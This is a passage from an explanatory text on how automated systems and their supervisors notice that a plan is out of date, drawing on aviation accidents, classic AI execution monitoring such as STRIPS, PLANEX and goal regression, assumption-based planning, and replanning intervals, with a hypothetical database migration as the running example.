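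The Dutch Safety Board's investigation helps explain why the three pilots did not notice sooner. Air traffic control had directed the aircraft so that it joined the approach path from above. To get down to the path, it had to descend quickly and lose speed, so the engines would have been at idle even with a working autothrottle. The low power became evidence of a fault only once the aircraft had reached the path and needed power to stay there, and by then the crew were occupied with their landing checks. The displays showed the word "RETARD", the name of the touchdown mode, but a pilot had to notice the label and realise that it was wrong for that height.

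The instrument had malfunctioned on two of the aircraft's previous eight landings, and both times the crews had dealt with it. The displays and the autothrottle were the same on those flights, so weak feedback made the accident more likely but not inevitable. More generally, Woods and Sarter write that mismatches between crews and automation occur occasionally and mostly do no harm, and that an accident needs other contributors, such as fatigue, unusual circumstances or a late handover of control.

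### A diagnosis that goes off track

Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, observed technicians looking for faults in electromechanical equipment with the help of an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from specialists. This work is much slower than flying an aircraft, so time pressure is less likely to explain why people fail to notice a problem. The program directed the diagnosis by prompting the technician for a measurement or an observation, then using the answer to choose the next prompt.

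The diagnosis often departed from the sequence the program's designers had planned. A technician might misread an instruction or make a slip, or the equipment might be in a condition that the rules did not cover. The program could not detect this and continued making requests as though nothing had gone wrong. Technicians who simply supplied the answers continued with the mistaken diagnosis. Those who formed their own view of the fault and used it to judge the requests were better at correcting the diagnosis.

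These people carried out every step themselves with the equipment in front of them, so neither speed nor distance from the work explains why they failed to notice. The failure had more to do with the job they had been given. A person can take a reading correctly without knowing what the program needs it for, but without knowing that, they have no basis for recognizing a strange request. A client who answered an agent's questions about the database move one at a time would have the same problem.

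Woods and Sarter consider the common remedy of letting the person interrupt the machine and take over completely a poor way to share work. While the machine is in control, it doesn't benefit from what the person knows, and the person who takes over has to start in the middle of a worsening situation without the machine's help.

### Automation that covers for other automation

The most recent evidence suggests that supervision becomes harder as the number of automated systems grows. Rayo and colleagues (2025) re-analysed eighteen aviation incidents and accidents, tracing what the automation did as each one developed. One of their findings, listed in Woods's slides, is that an automated system can hide the misbehaviour of another. It may also compensate for that misbehaviour until the aircraft is in an unusual state that is even harder for the crew to recover from.

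Both halves of that finding apply to the Amsterdam crash. The autothrottle left the aircraft without power, and the autopilot held it on its flight path by giving up speed. Anyone watching only the path would have concluded that all was well.

Rayo and colleagues also found that systems meant to limit the effects of a failure can themselves fail. If a warning does not sound, the crew may take longer to find the problem or look in the wrong place, and a false warning may lead them to act inappropriately. Crews can be unsure which system controls which function, and the automation may change its own configuration without making this clear. Even so, the crews played a central part in resolving these situations by switching systems off or changing which ones were in control. One reason to improve feedback is to help crews do this, which they already do well when they have the chance.

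Hörhager (2025), in *Aircraft automation and human performance*, examined a larger set of 496 incidents from NASA's reporting system. She attributes some of pilots' excessive trust in automation to complex systems that are not transparent enough and that pilots do not fully understand. She also notes that pilots mostly view automation favourably and that accident rates are falling, so its overall record is good despite these failures.

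### Finding surprises before anyone flies

Researchers can also look for mismatches before a system is built. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, shows how in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*. He describes both the automation and the operator's understanding of it as finite sets of states, with rules for moving from one state to another. A *model checker*, a program that systematically explores the states a system can reach, then runs the two descriptions together and searches for any sequence of events that makes them disagree.

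Rushby tried the method on a known problem with the autopilot of the MD-88 airliner, which pilots called "kill the capture". In simplified form, it happens like this:

1. The pilot sets a target altitude and a rate of climb. The pilot expects the aircraft to level off at the target, and the autopilot is set to do so.
2. As the aircraft nears the target, the autopilot enters its capture mode and begins to level off.
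3. The pilot adjusts the rate of climb. This cancels the capture, and the autopilot climbs at the new rate with no altitude at which to stop.
4. The pilot still expects the aircraft to level off, and it flies through the target.

Each of these actions is reasonable, and a simulator test would reveal the problem only if a pilot happened to turn the right knob in the few seconds that mattered. A model checker covers every possible order of events in the model. Designers can then change the controls, or instructors can warn pilots about that sequence.

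The method depends heavily on how the operator's beliefs are described. Researchers can take the description from training manuals or experts, but the 20 pilots in the Boeing simulator held many different beliefs about the same automation, so the method may not reveal a mismatch that affects only some pilots. Model checking is also limited to events included in the model. Unless the model allows for an instrument that shows the wrong height, checking it can't reveal that the autothrottle will idle the engines at 2,000 feet. Rushby presents the method as a way to support human factors specialists, not replace them.

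### People persist too

In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed while approaching Cape Cod, Massachusetts, to land, killing the captain. The first officer had noticed that they were too low and said so. The captain did not reply, but he rarely did, and he often flew low. He was also the president of the airline and had recently hired the first officer. The first officer did not realise that the captain had become incapacitated, possibly by a heart attack.

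Norman uses this crash as evidence that people can be cut off from what is happening even when no automation is involved. The first officer was cut off from the captain's condition, since the captain's silence looked much like his usual behaviour. But the first officer also had the instruments, and America's National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that the steep descent and high airspeed should have worried him whatever was wrong with the captain. A clearer display of the aircraft's height would have given him no new information, since he had already said aloud what it would have shown.

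Norman also reports a United Airlines simulator study in which captains pretended to become subtly incapacitated during an approach. A quarter of the aircraft hit the simulated ground. The other crew members took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise and correct the problem, and first officers were markedly reluctant to take control. Some of the delay came from failing to recognise what had happened, which is a separate problem from reluctance to take control.

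Researchers call this failure a *plan continuation error*, which means sticking to a course of action when new evidence calls for a change. Judith Orasanu, a psychologist at NASA, and her colleagues found many examples in an NTSB review of 37 American airline accidents between 1978 and 1990, where it was the most common kind of poor decision. The signs that the plan should change were often ambiguous and arrived one by one, so no single moment clearly called for a new decision. Turning back also meant extra work, delay and possibly having to explain the decision, whereas continuing needed no justification.

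In *The Limits of Expertise* (2007), Key Dismukes, Benjamin Berman and Loukia Loukopoulos examined 19 airline accidents that the NTSB had attributed mainly to crew error. They asked whether other experienced pilots, with only the information available at the time, would have been vulnerable to the same mistakes, and generally concluded that they would. Crews repeatedly stuck to their plan after circumstances had changed, and Dismukes and his colleagues thought this tendency grew stronger near the end of a task. If so, crews become less likely to reconsider an approach as they run out of height and time to recover from a bad one.

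### The go-around rule

Airlines can measure how often crews persist with a landing they should abandon, because they set a rule for when to abandon one and flight recorders show whether crews followed it. At a fixed height, often 1,000 feet in cloud and 500 feet in clear weather, an aircraft must be on the right path, at the right speed and ready to land. If it isn't, the approach is *unstable* and the crew must go around.

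The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit research organisation, estimates that 3 to 4 per cent of approaches are unstable and that crews continue to a landing in about 97 per cent of them. Pilots can follow the rule to abandon an unstable approach without detecting a hidden mode, because they know the height, the speed and what the rule requires.

The Amsterdam approach was among the unstable ones. The Dutch Safety Board found that it did not meet the airline's conditions at 1,000 feet and that the crew should have gone around. The crew did not know that the autothrottle was in the wrong mode, but the unstable approach was reason enough to abandon the landing. A go-around at that point would have required high power while the aircraft was still more than twice as high as it was when the stall warning came.

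Some of the continued approaches in the 97 per cent reflect a reasonable judgement about a strict rule, though the overall figure cannot show how many. The foundation found that many pilots and managers considered the limits unrealistic, and that airlines often did nothing when crews ignored them. A pilot who is slightly fast at 1,000 feet may correctly judge that the speed will be right a few seconds later. Going around also carries risk, because it demands a rapid series of actions close to the ground.

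### Does hindsight create the pattern?

Most of the evidence on persistence is open to a serious objection, because investigators study continued plans that ended badly and already know which signs mattered when they read the record. Woods and Sarter observe that such reviewers tend to ask how the crew could have missed the critical piece of information, although it was one of many at the time. Dekker's objection to accident studies also applies, since other crews may continue in much the same circumstances and land safely.

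The go-around figures partly answer this objection, because the recorders capture every unstable approach, however it ended. They also confirm that persistence is normal and nearly always ends safely. At a rate of 3.5 per cent, a million approaches would include 35,000 unstable ones, and crews would break the rule by continuing about 34,000 of them. Accidents are far rarer than that, so predicting a crash each time would almost always be wrong.

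Accident records make continuing an unstable approach look more likely to end in disaster than it is, but it could still be much more dangerous than landing from a stable one. Suppose, as an invented example, that one approach in a million ends in an accident, and that half of those accidents follow continued unstable approaches. The risk is then about 1 in 68,000 for a continued unstable approach, roughly 28 times the risk of 1 in 1.9 million for a stable one.

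We can also test the objection by looking at what influences crews' decisions to continue. In a 1999 study, Dale Rhoda and Margo Pawlak of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory compared radar records of thunderstorms around Dallas–Fort Worth with the paths of arriving aircraft. In about 2,000 encounters, crews flew through the storm roughly two thirds of the time, so crews who crashed were not unusual in entering one. Crews were more likely to fly through a storm when they were close to the airport, following another aircraft or running late. Following another aircraft may be sensible, since the one ahead has just tested the route. But a delay is not evidence of how dangerous a storm is, so if lateness made crews more willing to enter one, something other than evidence about the weather was affecting their decisions.

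The simulator experiments avoid hindsight in a different way. Johnson and Pritchett chose the fault in advance and counted all 12 pilots, including the two who caught it, so they didn't select cases by knowing which ones ended in a crash. The artificial setting may have made the pilots more alert than usual, because they knew they were being studied, or less careful, because nobody could get hurt.

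Individual pilots would struggle to learn the true risk from their own experience. Using the same invented figures, a pilot who makes 10,000 approaches in a career will continue about 340 unstable ones, with only a 1 in 200 chance that any of them ends in an accident. Nearly every pilot will therefore retire without ever having had an accident after continuing an unstable approach. To detect the difference in risk, an airline would have to combine the records of many pilots, and probably include records from other airlines.

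## How can a machine work out which facts its plan still depends on?

The people supervising a machine often miss evidence that its plan is out of date, so it would help if the machine could look for that evidence itself. But thousands of facts about a company's computers may change between Monday and Friday, and the agent can't check them all. It needs a way to pick out the few that matter to the database move.

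*Execution monitoring* means checking, while a plan runs, whether the observed world matches what the plan requires. Researchers worked out the basic method around 1970 for a robot that pushed boxes. The method identifies exactly which facts a plan depends on if somebody has described the goal and the actions correctly, but identifying those facts is harder when the descriptions are wrong or missing.

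### Shakey and its triangle tables

From 1966 to 1972, researchers at the Stanford Research Institute worked on a mobile robot nicknamed Shakey. *Shakey The Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) reprints parts of their technical reports. Shakey had a television camera, touch sensors and a bar for pushing boxes, and a computer steered it by radio. Its environment had seven rooms, eight doors and several boxes about two feet high.

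One program, STRIPS, planned what the robot should do, and another, PLANEX, carried out the plan. As Fikes, Hart and Nilsson explain in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (1972), STRIPS worked from a description of each action in three parts:

- *Preconditions* are the facts that must be true before the robot can act.
- *Additions* are the facts that the action makes true.
- *Deletions* are the facts that it makes false.

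The additions and deletions together are the action's *effects*. For example, a robot can push a box through a door only if it is in the same room as the box and the door leads to the next room. Afterwards, the robot and the box are both in the next room.

STRIPS planned by looking for an action that would add facts bringing the goal closer, then treating that action's preconditions as new goals. By the time the plan was complete, STRIPS had therefore worked out what each step was for. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson kept this information in a *triangle table*, which has a row and a column for each step. A step's column lists the facts it makes true, for as long as later steps leave them true. Its row lists the facts that earlier steps have supplied and marks the ones the step needs. An extra column on the left lists the facts each step needs from the starting situation. The table is triangular because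 a step can use only what came before it.

PLANEX could use this table to find the *kernel* for each point in the plan, which is the set of facts that must already be true for all the remaining steps to work. Before each action, PLANEX searched for the latest true kernel, starting from the goal and moving backwards. If the goal was already satisfied, it stopped. If the latest true kernel was the one before step 4, it carried out step 4, even if it had skipped step 3. If it found no true kernel, it called STRIPS to make a new plan.

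The robot could have avoided most of this by making a new plan after every step, but Fikes and colleagues rejected that as too slow. Without reusing earlier plans, STRIPS took between 3 and 14 minutes on each of four test problems.

*Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) describes how Fikes expected a run to go when the robot's model of its surroundings was wrong. The task was to push three boxes together. The model had Box 1 in the wrong place, left out another box, and showed a closed door as open.

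1. The robot sets off for Box 1 and bumps into the box missing from its model. It backs away, takes a picture and adds the box to the model. The same kernel is still the latest true one, so it tries again by another route.
2. Box 1 isn't where the robot expected it. Another picture shows that it is already next to Box 2, so PLANEX skips the step of pushing them together.
3. The robot goes to fetch Box 3 from the next room and finds the door closed. No kernel is true any more, so STRIPS plans a detour through a third room.
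4. Once Box 3 is in the right room, PLANEX returns to the original plan for the final push.

The open door was in the kernel from the start. PLANEX found it true because it checked the model, which was wrong. Fikes accounts for this in his guarantee that the remaining steps will complete the task if the kernel is true in the robot's actual environment and the actions have the effects given in their descriptions.

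The idea has lasted. Nilsson (1985), in *Triangle Tables*, returned to it as the possible basis of a general language for programming robots.

### Working backwards from the goal

PLANEX and several later systems worked backwards from a plan's goal to find what the plan still needed, but did not describe this as *goal regression*. *Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution* (Fritz and McIlraith, 2007) formally defined the method in a way that engineers can apply to plans from other kinds of planner.

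Let K(i) be the facts that must be true before step i, P(i) the preconditions of that step, and A(i) its additions. For a plan of n steps, K(n + 1) is the goal itself. For every earlier point:

**K(i) = P(i) ∪ (K(i + 1) − A(i))**

The symbol ∪ means "together with" and the minus sign means "without". Before step i, the agent needs the facts that step requires, together with any facts needed afterwards that the step won't supply. If the step deletes a fact in K(i + 1), the set needed afterwards, no starting situation will make the plan work.

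To apply this to the database move, somebody must first describe the four steps. Stopping the application's writes has no precondition worth listing. Copying requires that the writes have stopped and that the new server has room. Redirecting the application requires a complete, current copy. Deleting the old database requires that the application is using the new one.

Suppose the client states the goal as "the application uses the new database and the old one is gone". Step 4 deletes the old database, so before that step only the application's use of the new one has to be true. Step 3 redirects the application to the new database, so before that step the agent needs only the complete copy. Working backwards through the earlier steps in the same way gives the middle column of the table.

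| Before this step | What must be true | What must also be true if the goal includes "no data in use is lost" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop writes | The new server has room | Only the application uses the old database |
| 2. Copy the data | Writes have stopped, and the new server has room | Only the application uses the old database |
| 3. Redirect the application | The copy is complete and current | Only the application uses the old database |
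| 4. Delete the old database | The application uses the new database | Nothing uses the old database |

The right-hand column comes from adding "no data in use is lost" to the goal. Deleting a database destroys the data of any system that still uses it, so nothing may be using the old one just before step 4. Redirecting takes the application off the old database, so before step 3 the application may still be using it but nothing else may. Copying data and stopping writes don't alter who uses the database, and the condition carries back unchanged to the start of the plan. (Strictly, every row should also say that no data has been lost already.)

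When the billing system connects on Wednesday, the right-hand entry becomes false in every row. An agent that tests it on Friday morning, before stopping any writes, discovers that the plan can't reach its goal. With the shorter goal, none of the conditions covers other users of the database, so the agent would find that every condition holds and delete the billing records.

With these descriptions, the agent watches for new users only if the client wrote "no data in use is lost" into the goal and the description of deletion includes the damage it does to other users. Without both, regression can't work out that the plan depends on the database being unused. An engineer could instead make "nothing uses this database" a precondition of deletion, which would protect every plan that deletes a database. Either way, someone has to write down a fact that seemed too obvious to mention on Monday.

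PLANEX's rule of resuming from the latest true kernel would create another danger here. Suppose an engineer points the application at the new, still empty database on Thursday to test the connection. The application now uses the new database, which is the only condition the middle column lists for step 4. An agent following PLANEX's rule would therefore skip the copy and delete the application's own data. The original order was safe because redirecting the application required a complete copy, although deletion itself did not. Skipping steps is harmless when the worst result is a box in the wrong room, but the preconditions for a deletion need to include the complete copy as well.

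### How far ahead to check

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* distinguishes three kinds of monitoring. *Action monitoring* checks whether the preconditions of the next action hold. *Plan monitoring* checks whether the rest of the plan will still succeed, which is what kernels are for. *Goal monitoring* checks whether the agent should be pursuing a different goal.

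If the new server's disk fills up on Thursday, action monitoring detects this on Friday, just before the copy. By then the agent has stopped the application's writes, so users have lost service unnecessarily. Plan monitoring detects the problem before step 1, because room on the server is a condition of the plan from the start.

Neither would reveal that the client had agreed on Thursday to sell the application, because every condition in the table would still be true. To detect that, the agent would have to monitor the goal, which requires knowing something about why the client wanted it.

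Researchers have made some progress on this for goals that an agent adopts on its own. *Explanation-based Goal Monitors for Autonomous Agents* (Dannenhauer, Molineaux and Cox, 2019) assumes that the agent formed its goal because it observed something unexpected. The monitors generate explanations of the events that might have caused the surprise. An agent that keeps such an explanation has a record of why it adopted the goal, which it can check later. When a goal comes from a client, the agent has no such record unless the client supplies the reason. If the agent knew that the client wanted the move because the old server kept failing, it could at least watch for the server's repair, though this would not reveal the sale.

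### Watching the reasons for choosing a plan

Besides the facts that make a plan work and the reasons for wanting its goal, a machine can monitor the reasons for choosing that plan over others. Veloso, Pollack and Cox (1998), in *Rationale-Based Monitoring for Planning in Dynamic Environments*, describe monitors that do this. They focused on changes that happen during planning, since planning a holiday or a military operation can take hours or days. They built the monitors into a planner called Prodigy, which created them as it made each decision.

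Some of the monitors watch the same kinds of fact as a triangle table, such as the preconditions of steps in the current plan. Others watch the options that the planner rejected. Suppose the client had preferred to repair the old server but chose to move the database because the part was unavailable. If the part arrives on Wednesday, every condition in the table still holds and the move would still succeed. But the client would probably want to know that the part had arrived, and only a monitor on the rejected option would detect this.

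Veloso, Pollack and Cox also deal with a problem very close to the billing case. Planners usually handle a condition containing the word "every" by listing the things it covers at that moment. Suppose an agent may delete an old database only after moving every system that uses it. On Monday the list has one entry, the application, so the planner adds a step to redirect it. The plan now refers only to the application, not to every system that uses the database. On Friday, the agent confirms that it has moved the one system on its list and deletes the database, even if other systems have started using it since Monday.

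Their solution is a monitor that tracks what is on the list. In their example, a truck has to collect all the packages in Pittsburgh, and the monitor fires when another package arrives there. In the database move, it would fire when billing connects on Wednesday.

When a monitor detects a change, the planner can add steps, cut steps that are no longer needed, or switch to a plan it had set aside. A new package requires another loading step. If fog closes Pittsburgh to a helicopter, the planner has to find another way to get there. Veloso and colleagues were still developing a method for deciding whether a change was worth responding to. Without such a method, a planner with many monitors could spend its time revising sound plans.

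### Checking whether the plan is still the best one

Robots that play football observe the field about ten times a second, and each time they have to decide whether to carry on or make a new plan. In RoboCup, a football competition for robots, Fritz and McIlraith found that teams often replanned when they didn't need to, or ignored changes that mattered. After an opponent moves, a robot's plan may still lead to a goal, but a different plan may now be quicker.

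Fritz and McIlraith extend goal regression to the comparison between plans. A planner searching for the lowest-cost plan explores some alternatives only partly. Their method stores the cost of the chosen plan, and a cost for each of these alternatives, as formulas of the current facts. When a fact differs from what the planner expected, the monitor recalculates only the formulas that contain it.

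They illustrate this with an agent that drives to one of two markets, buys some goods and takes them to a depot. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the drive costs 10 via Market 1 and 30 via Market 2, and each item costs 3 at Market 1 and 2 at Market 2. For 10 items, the totals are 40 and 50, so Market 1 is better. If the order grows to 25 items, the totals are 85 and 80, and the agent should reconsider. The original plan would still deliver the goods, so a monitor that checks only whether the plan works would not react. The price at a third market that the planner never considered appears in neither cost formula, so a monitor that tracks those formulas can ignore changes to it.

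Fritz and McIlraith tested this on a standard shopping problem by systematically altering facts and comparing their monitor with replanning from scratch. Across 2,574 cases, the monitor was on average about 209 times as fast as replanning, and it was slower in only eight.

| What the monitor concluded | Cases |
|---|---|
| The plan was still the best | 1,785 |
| The plan no longer worked | 105 |
| The plan worked but might not be the best | 684 |

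In 340 of the last 684 cases, replanning showed that the original plan was still the best, so about 43 per cent of the monitor's 789 calls for a new plan were unnecessary. This is mild overadaptation, since it wasted only computing time. In exchange, Fritz and McIlraith could prove that the monitor never continues with a plan that has stopped being the best, as long as its model is correct.

Adding the 340 to the 1,785 shows that the original plan remained the best in 83 per cent of cases. The researchers chose which alterations to make, so this figure can't be used to estimate how often real changes matter. But it does show why an agent that replans after every change would waste much of its effort. Which plan is best also depends on what somebody has set the model to minimise. An agent that minimised only computing time might find a quicker way to move the database, even if using it kept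 the application offline all day.

### Premises that nobody has put in a model

All these methods need a formal description of the world, which rarely includes assumptions such as "no other team will start using this database" or "the client still wants the application moved". People who write long-range plans for organisations have the same difficulty and have developed a less formal way to deal with it.

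James Dewar and his colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed *Assumption-Based Planning* for the US Army and published it in 1993. Planners start with an existing plan and identify its assumptions. An assumption is *load-bearing* if its failure would force major changes to the plan, and *vulnerable* if it could plausibly fail during the plan's lifetime. For each assumption that is both, the planners choose *signposts*, which are events or measurements that would show it beginning to fail. They also look for *shaping actions*, which help keep the assumption true, and *hedging actions*, which prepare for its failure.

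Walker (2014), in *Adapt or Perish*, describes a related method, Dynamic Adaptive Planning, which attaches *triggers* to the signposts. A trigger is a level or event at which the organisation carries out a response it has already prepared. This matters for an automated system because a warning achieves little if nobody has decided how to respond. Walker also advises planners to involve the agencies that will manage the plan and other interested parties when listing the conditions for success, because they may know of conditions the planners would miss.

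Applied to the database move, the method might produce something like this on Monday:

| Assumption | Signpost | Trigger | Prepared response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the application uses the old database | The record of connections to it | Any unfamiliar system connects | Hold the deletion and tell the client |
| The new server has room for the copy | Its free disk space | Free space falls below twice the size of the data | Ask for more space before Friday |
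| The client still wants the application moved | The client's record of decisions about it | Any new decision about its ownership or location | Ask the client to confirm the move |

The last row covers the sale to the buyer. As a shaping action, the client could block new connections to the old database until Friday or tell the other teams about the move. Either way, the billing team would find out on Wednesday that it was connecting to a database due for deletion. As a hedge, the agent could disconnect the old database and keep it for a month before deleting it. Billing would still stop working on Friday, but its records would survive.

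Unlike regression, Assumption-Based Planning has no procedure that derives the list of assumptions from the plan. People have to think of them, and the client could easily leave out the first row for the same reason nobody wrote it down in the original story. Walker cites uses of his method in planning for floods, airports and road pricing, among other things. These uses show that planners find it practical, but not that signposts usually reveal a failing assumption in time. The method's main advantage is that it can include almost any assumption people can put into words.

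### Language-model agents that check their own steps

AI agents based on language models seldom have a formal model of the systems they work on. Many write a plan in ordinary language and judge from what they see whether each step has worked.

*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) studied such agents on 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop and setting it as the user's home store. The agent first divides its task into subgoals. After working on each one, it uses a language model to judge whether the resulting page and its recent actions show that it has achieved the subgoal. If several attempts fail, the agent decides whether to continue from the last successful subgoal or write a new plan from scratch.

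Aghzal, Stein and Yao report that one round of replanning substantially improved both subgoal completion and overall success. The agents may have benefited mainly from what they learned about the website in their failed attempts. The improvement did not come from plans that looked more like people's. For plans in ordinary language, the share of human-written steps with a direct match fell from 60.6 per cent to 56.1 per cent after replanning.

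The study also compared ordinary language with PDDL, a formal planning language that gives each action explicit preconditions and effects, much as STRIPS does. Before replanning, 84.6 per cent of the steps in the PDDL plans corresponded to something in the human plan, compared with 70.6 per cent for ordinary language. A PDDL plan also provides the preconditions and effects that goal regression needs, but the agents used PDDL to write better plans, not to work out which facts the remaining steps depended on.

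*PreFlect* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) argues that waiting for a step to fail is not enough when the step can't be undone, such as deleting an important file. The paper's agent therefore checks its plan before acting, using a short list of common mistakes drawn from earlier successes and failures. One such mistake is not checking an answer against all the conditions in the request. During the task, the agent can also replan if it stops making progress or finds that the plan is no longer feasible.

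On GAIA, a set of tasks that require web browsing and other tools, this system solved 58.18 per cent with the model GPT-4.1 and 59.39 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Wang and colleagues report average improvements of 17.14 per cent and 11.68 per cent respectively over the systems they compared. Those gains are for the whole system, so they don't show how much replanning contributed by itself. The models in both studies date from 2025, and newer ones may gain more or less from the same checks.

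These checks would help with a full disk but would do little about billing, where all four steps succeed. A review of the plan on Monday would find nothing wrong either, since billing had not yet connected. To catch the problem, the agent would have to ask before the deletion what else had to be true, and then look. (A later section covers how often agents notice such changes when researchers test them.)

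Using a language model as the judge also adds a possible source of error. In the web study's main experiments, the same small model, GPT-5 nano, both acted and judged. Aghzal, Stein and Yao checked a sample of its judgements by hand. But a model that misreads a page while acting may well misread it again while judging, which would make its judgement a weaker check than it appears.

### What monitors miss

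Nobody can list every premise of a plan. The database move also assumes that the new server belongs to the client, that its clock is right and that nobody is about to turn off the building's power. Researchers in artificial intelligence call this the qualification problem, a term from the computer scientist John McCarthy.

Kvarnström, Heintz and Doherty (2008), in *A Temporal Logic-Based Planning and Execution Monitoring System*, start from the fact that no plan can cover every contingency. Their system lets engineers state how the machine and its surroundings ought to behave, in a logic that can express ideas such as "always" and "until". An engineer could require that a database remain in place until the last system has stopped using it. The rule would apply even if whoever wrote a plan had never thought about other users. Such rules reduce the number of premises each new plan has to state,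 but engineers can write them only for kinds of trouble they have imagined.

A monitor also needs true information. *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE*, which describes the SIPE planning system, assumes that new facts reach the monitor already in logical form, leaving aside the hard problem of producing them from sensor readings. At Buncefield, goal regression would have identified room in the tank as a premise of the filling plan, but the stuck gauge would still have shown that there was room. Software records can mislead similarly. If billing connects to the old database only at midnight, an agent that lists the current connections at noon will not find billing among them.

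Even with perfect information, a monitor can't react to changes its conditions don't cover. Working backwards from the goal of the May 2010 sell algorithm (regression) produces no condition about price, so a monitor built this way would have let the sale continue as prices collapsed.

Watching more facts helps, but it takes effort and produces more alarms. *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* treats the decision to monitor a fact as a balance between the cost of looking and the chance that the answer will change the plan. (The next section takes up that balance.)

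Some checks, like the wheel check that finally stopped the Cruise taxi, cover many premises with little effort because they don't rely on the plan's description of the world. In the database move, the agent could look for any writes to the old database after step 1. The agent has already stopped the application's writes, so a new write must come from something the plan left out, and the check would catch it even if nobody had thought of billing.

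## How often should an agent recheck its plan?

An agent that never rechecks its plan may spend hours carrying out a stale one, but constant rechecking may leave it little time for anything else. The best interval depends on how much work a check takes, how often the plan's premises fail, and how much harm a failure does before the agent notices. A short formula can combine these factors. Experiments with simulated agents, robots and video games support the basic trade-off, but they also show that replanning itself can do damage, which is easy to leave out of the calculation.

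### A rule for the interval

Suppose an agent checks its plan every *t* hours and each check costs *c*. It makes 1/*t* checks an hour, so checking costs *c*/*t* an hour. Suppose also that premises fail *r* times an hour, and that a failure costs *L* for every hour it goes unnoticed. A failure is equally likely at any point between two checks, so on average it lasts *t*/2 hours before the agent finds it. Adding the two costs gives:

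**cost per hour = c/t + rLt/2**

The first term falls as the interval grows and the second rises. Their sum is lowest where they are equal, which happens at:

**t = √(2c / (rL))**

If a check costs 0.5, a premise fails once every 50 hours (*r* = 0.02), and an unnoticed failure costs 100 an hour, the best interval between checks is √0.5 hours, or about 42 minutes.

| Interval | Hourly cost of checking | Hourly cost of unnoticed failures | Total |
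|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3.00 | 0.17 | 3.17 |
| 42 minutes | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 4 hours | 0.13 | 4.00 | 4.13 |

The interval doesn't have to be exact. An interval half or twice as long as the best one raises the total by only 25 per cent. The best interval depends on the square root of the failure rate, so an engineer who gets the rate wrong by a factor of four will get the interval wrong by a factor of two.

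The formula assumes that failures arrive at a steady rate and that two rarely occur between consecutive checks. It also assumes that harm builds up evenly over time, that the agent fixes the plan as soon as it finds a failure, and that checks make no mistakes. The last assumption is the least realistic, but it is easy to relax. If one check in 20 raises a false alarm that costs 20 to deal with, the average cost of a check rises to 1.5, and the best interval lengthens to 73 minutes. If each check has a 50% chance of finding a failure, the average failure lasts one and a half intervals instead of half an interval, and the best interval shortens to about 24 minutes.

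That second adjustment works only if each check has a fresh chance of success, which the stuck gauge at Buncefield did not offer.

### Steps that can't be undone

The formula doesn't work for a step like the deletion in the database move, which does all its harm at once, so discovering the billing connection 20 minutes later would not help.

Suppose the deletion would cost 10,000 if a premise had failed, with the other figures unchanged. An agent on the 42-minute schedule would reach the deletion an average of 21 minutes after its last check. The chance that a premise failed in that time is about 0.7 per cent, so the expected loss is about 71, while another check costs 0.5. A new check is worth making whenever the last one is more than nine seconds old. The agent should therefore check immediately before deleting anything, whatever its schedule.

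Even then, some gap remains between the check and the deletion, and the AWS outage showed how an unexpected delay can stretch it. (A later section explains how to close the gap.)

A plan that is waiting to start is the opposite case. The agent does not act on the plan from Monday to Friday, so a failed premise does little harm per hour, and the formula gives few checks or none. Under plan monitoring, the agent would still check on Friday before step 1.

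### Bold and cautious agents

Researchers in artificial intelligence have studied this trade-off in simulation since 1990, when Pollack and Ringuette published *Introducing the Tileworld*. Tileworld is a simulated environment that changes unpredictably while a robot plans and acts in it. Experimenters can adjust both the robot and the environment to see which way of deciding suits which conditions.

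In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) used a simplified simulated world in which an agent scores points by reaching holes that appear and disappear on a grid. They compared *bold* agents, which finish their current plan before reconsidering, with *cautious* agents, which reconsider at every opportunity, and varied how fast the world changed and how long planning took. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time reconsidering sound plans, but cautious agents did better when it changed fast.

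Ten years later, Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, added an agent that decides when to reconsider its plan. They drew on work by Russell and Wefald, who treated thinking as another action, worth taking only if the expected improvement in the agent's next move outweighs the time lost.

In Tileworld, an agent heading for a hole decides whether to replan by comparing two distances. It makes a rough estimate of how close the nearest new hole might be by dividing the average distance to a square on the grid by the number of holes it expects to have appeared since it last planned. If its target is closer than that, it keeps going. For example, if the average distance is 10 steps and it expects two new holes, it replans unless its target is less than five steps away.

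Schut and Wooldridge tested the three kinds of agent on a grid 20 squares wide, in runs of 15,000 time steps. They measured each agent's score as a share of the highest score it could have achieved. When planning took no time, the adaptive agent beat the other two at every rate of change.

More surprisingly, the bold agent also beat the cautious one in slowly changing worlds, even though reconsidering took the cautious agent no time. Schut and Wooldridge appeal to the intuition that it is better to stick with a plan when little is changing, but this doesn't explain why the cautious agent did worse. It may have kept turning towards whichever hole was nearest and wasted part of each journey. If so, changing plans made it less effective, apart from any time spent planning.

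When each plan took four time steps to make, the cautious agent's performance suffered most, because it planned again after every move and so could move in at most one time step out of five. The adaptive agent scored about as well as the bold one with far fewer moves. Schut and Wooldridge count this in the adaptive agent's favor, which is fair if moving uses fuel or wears out a machine.

They also found that the adaptive agent replanned sooner when planning took longer, whereas the interval formula gives fewer checks as each check takes longer. They attribute this to more holes appearing while the agent is planning, which makes its plan more likely to be out of date. But the rule they gave the agent in Tileworld left out the loss from time spent planning, which their general model subtracts. The agent therefore had no way to cut back on planning when it took longer, so its behaviour is weak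 evidence against the formula.

Schut and Wooldridge told the agent how often holes appeared, and they acknowledge that this is a demanding requirement. An agent working on a company's computers would have to estimate how often its assumptions stop being true, probably from a short record.

### Robots that move before looking again

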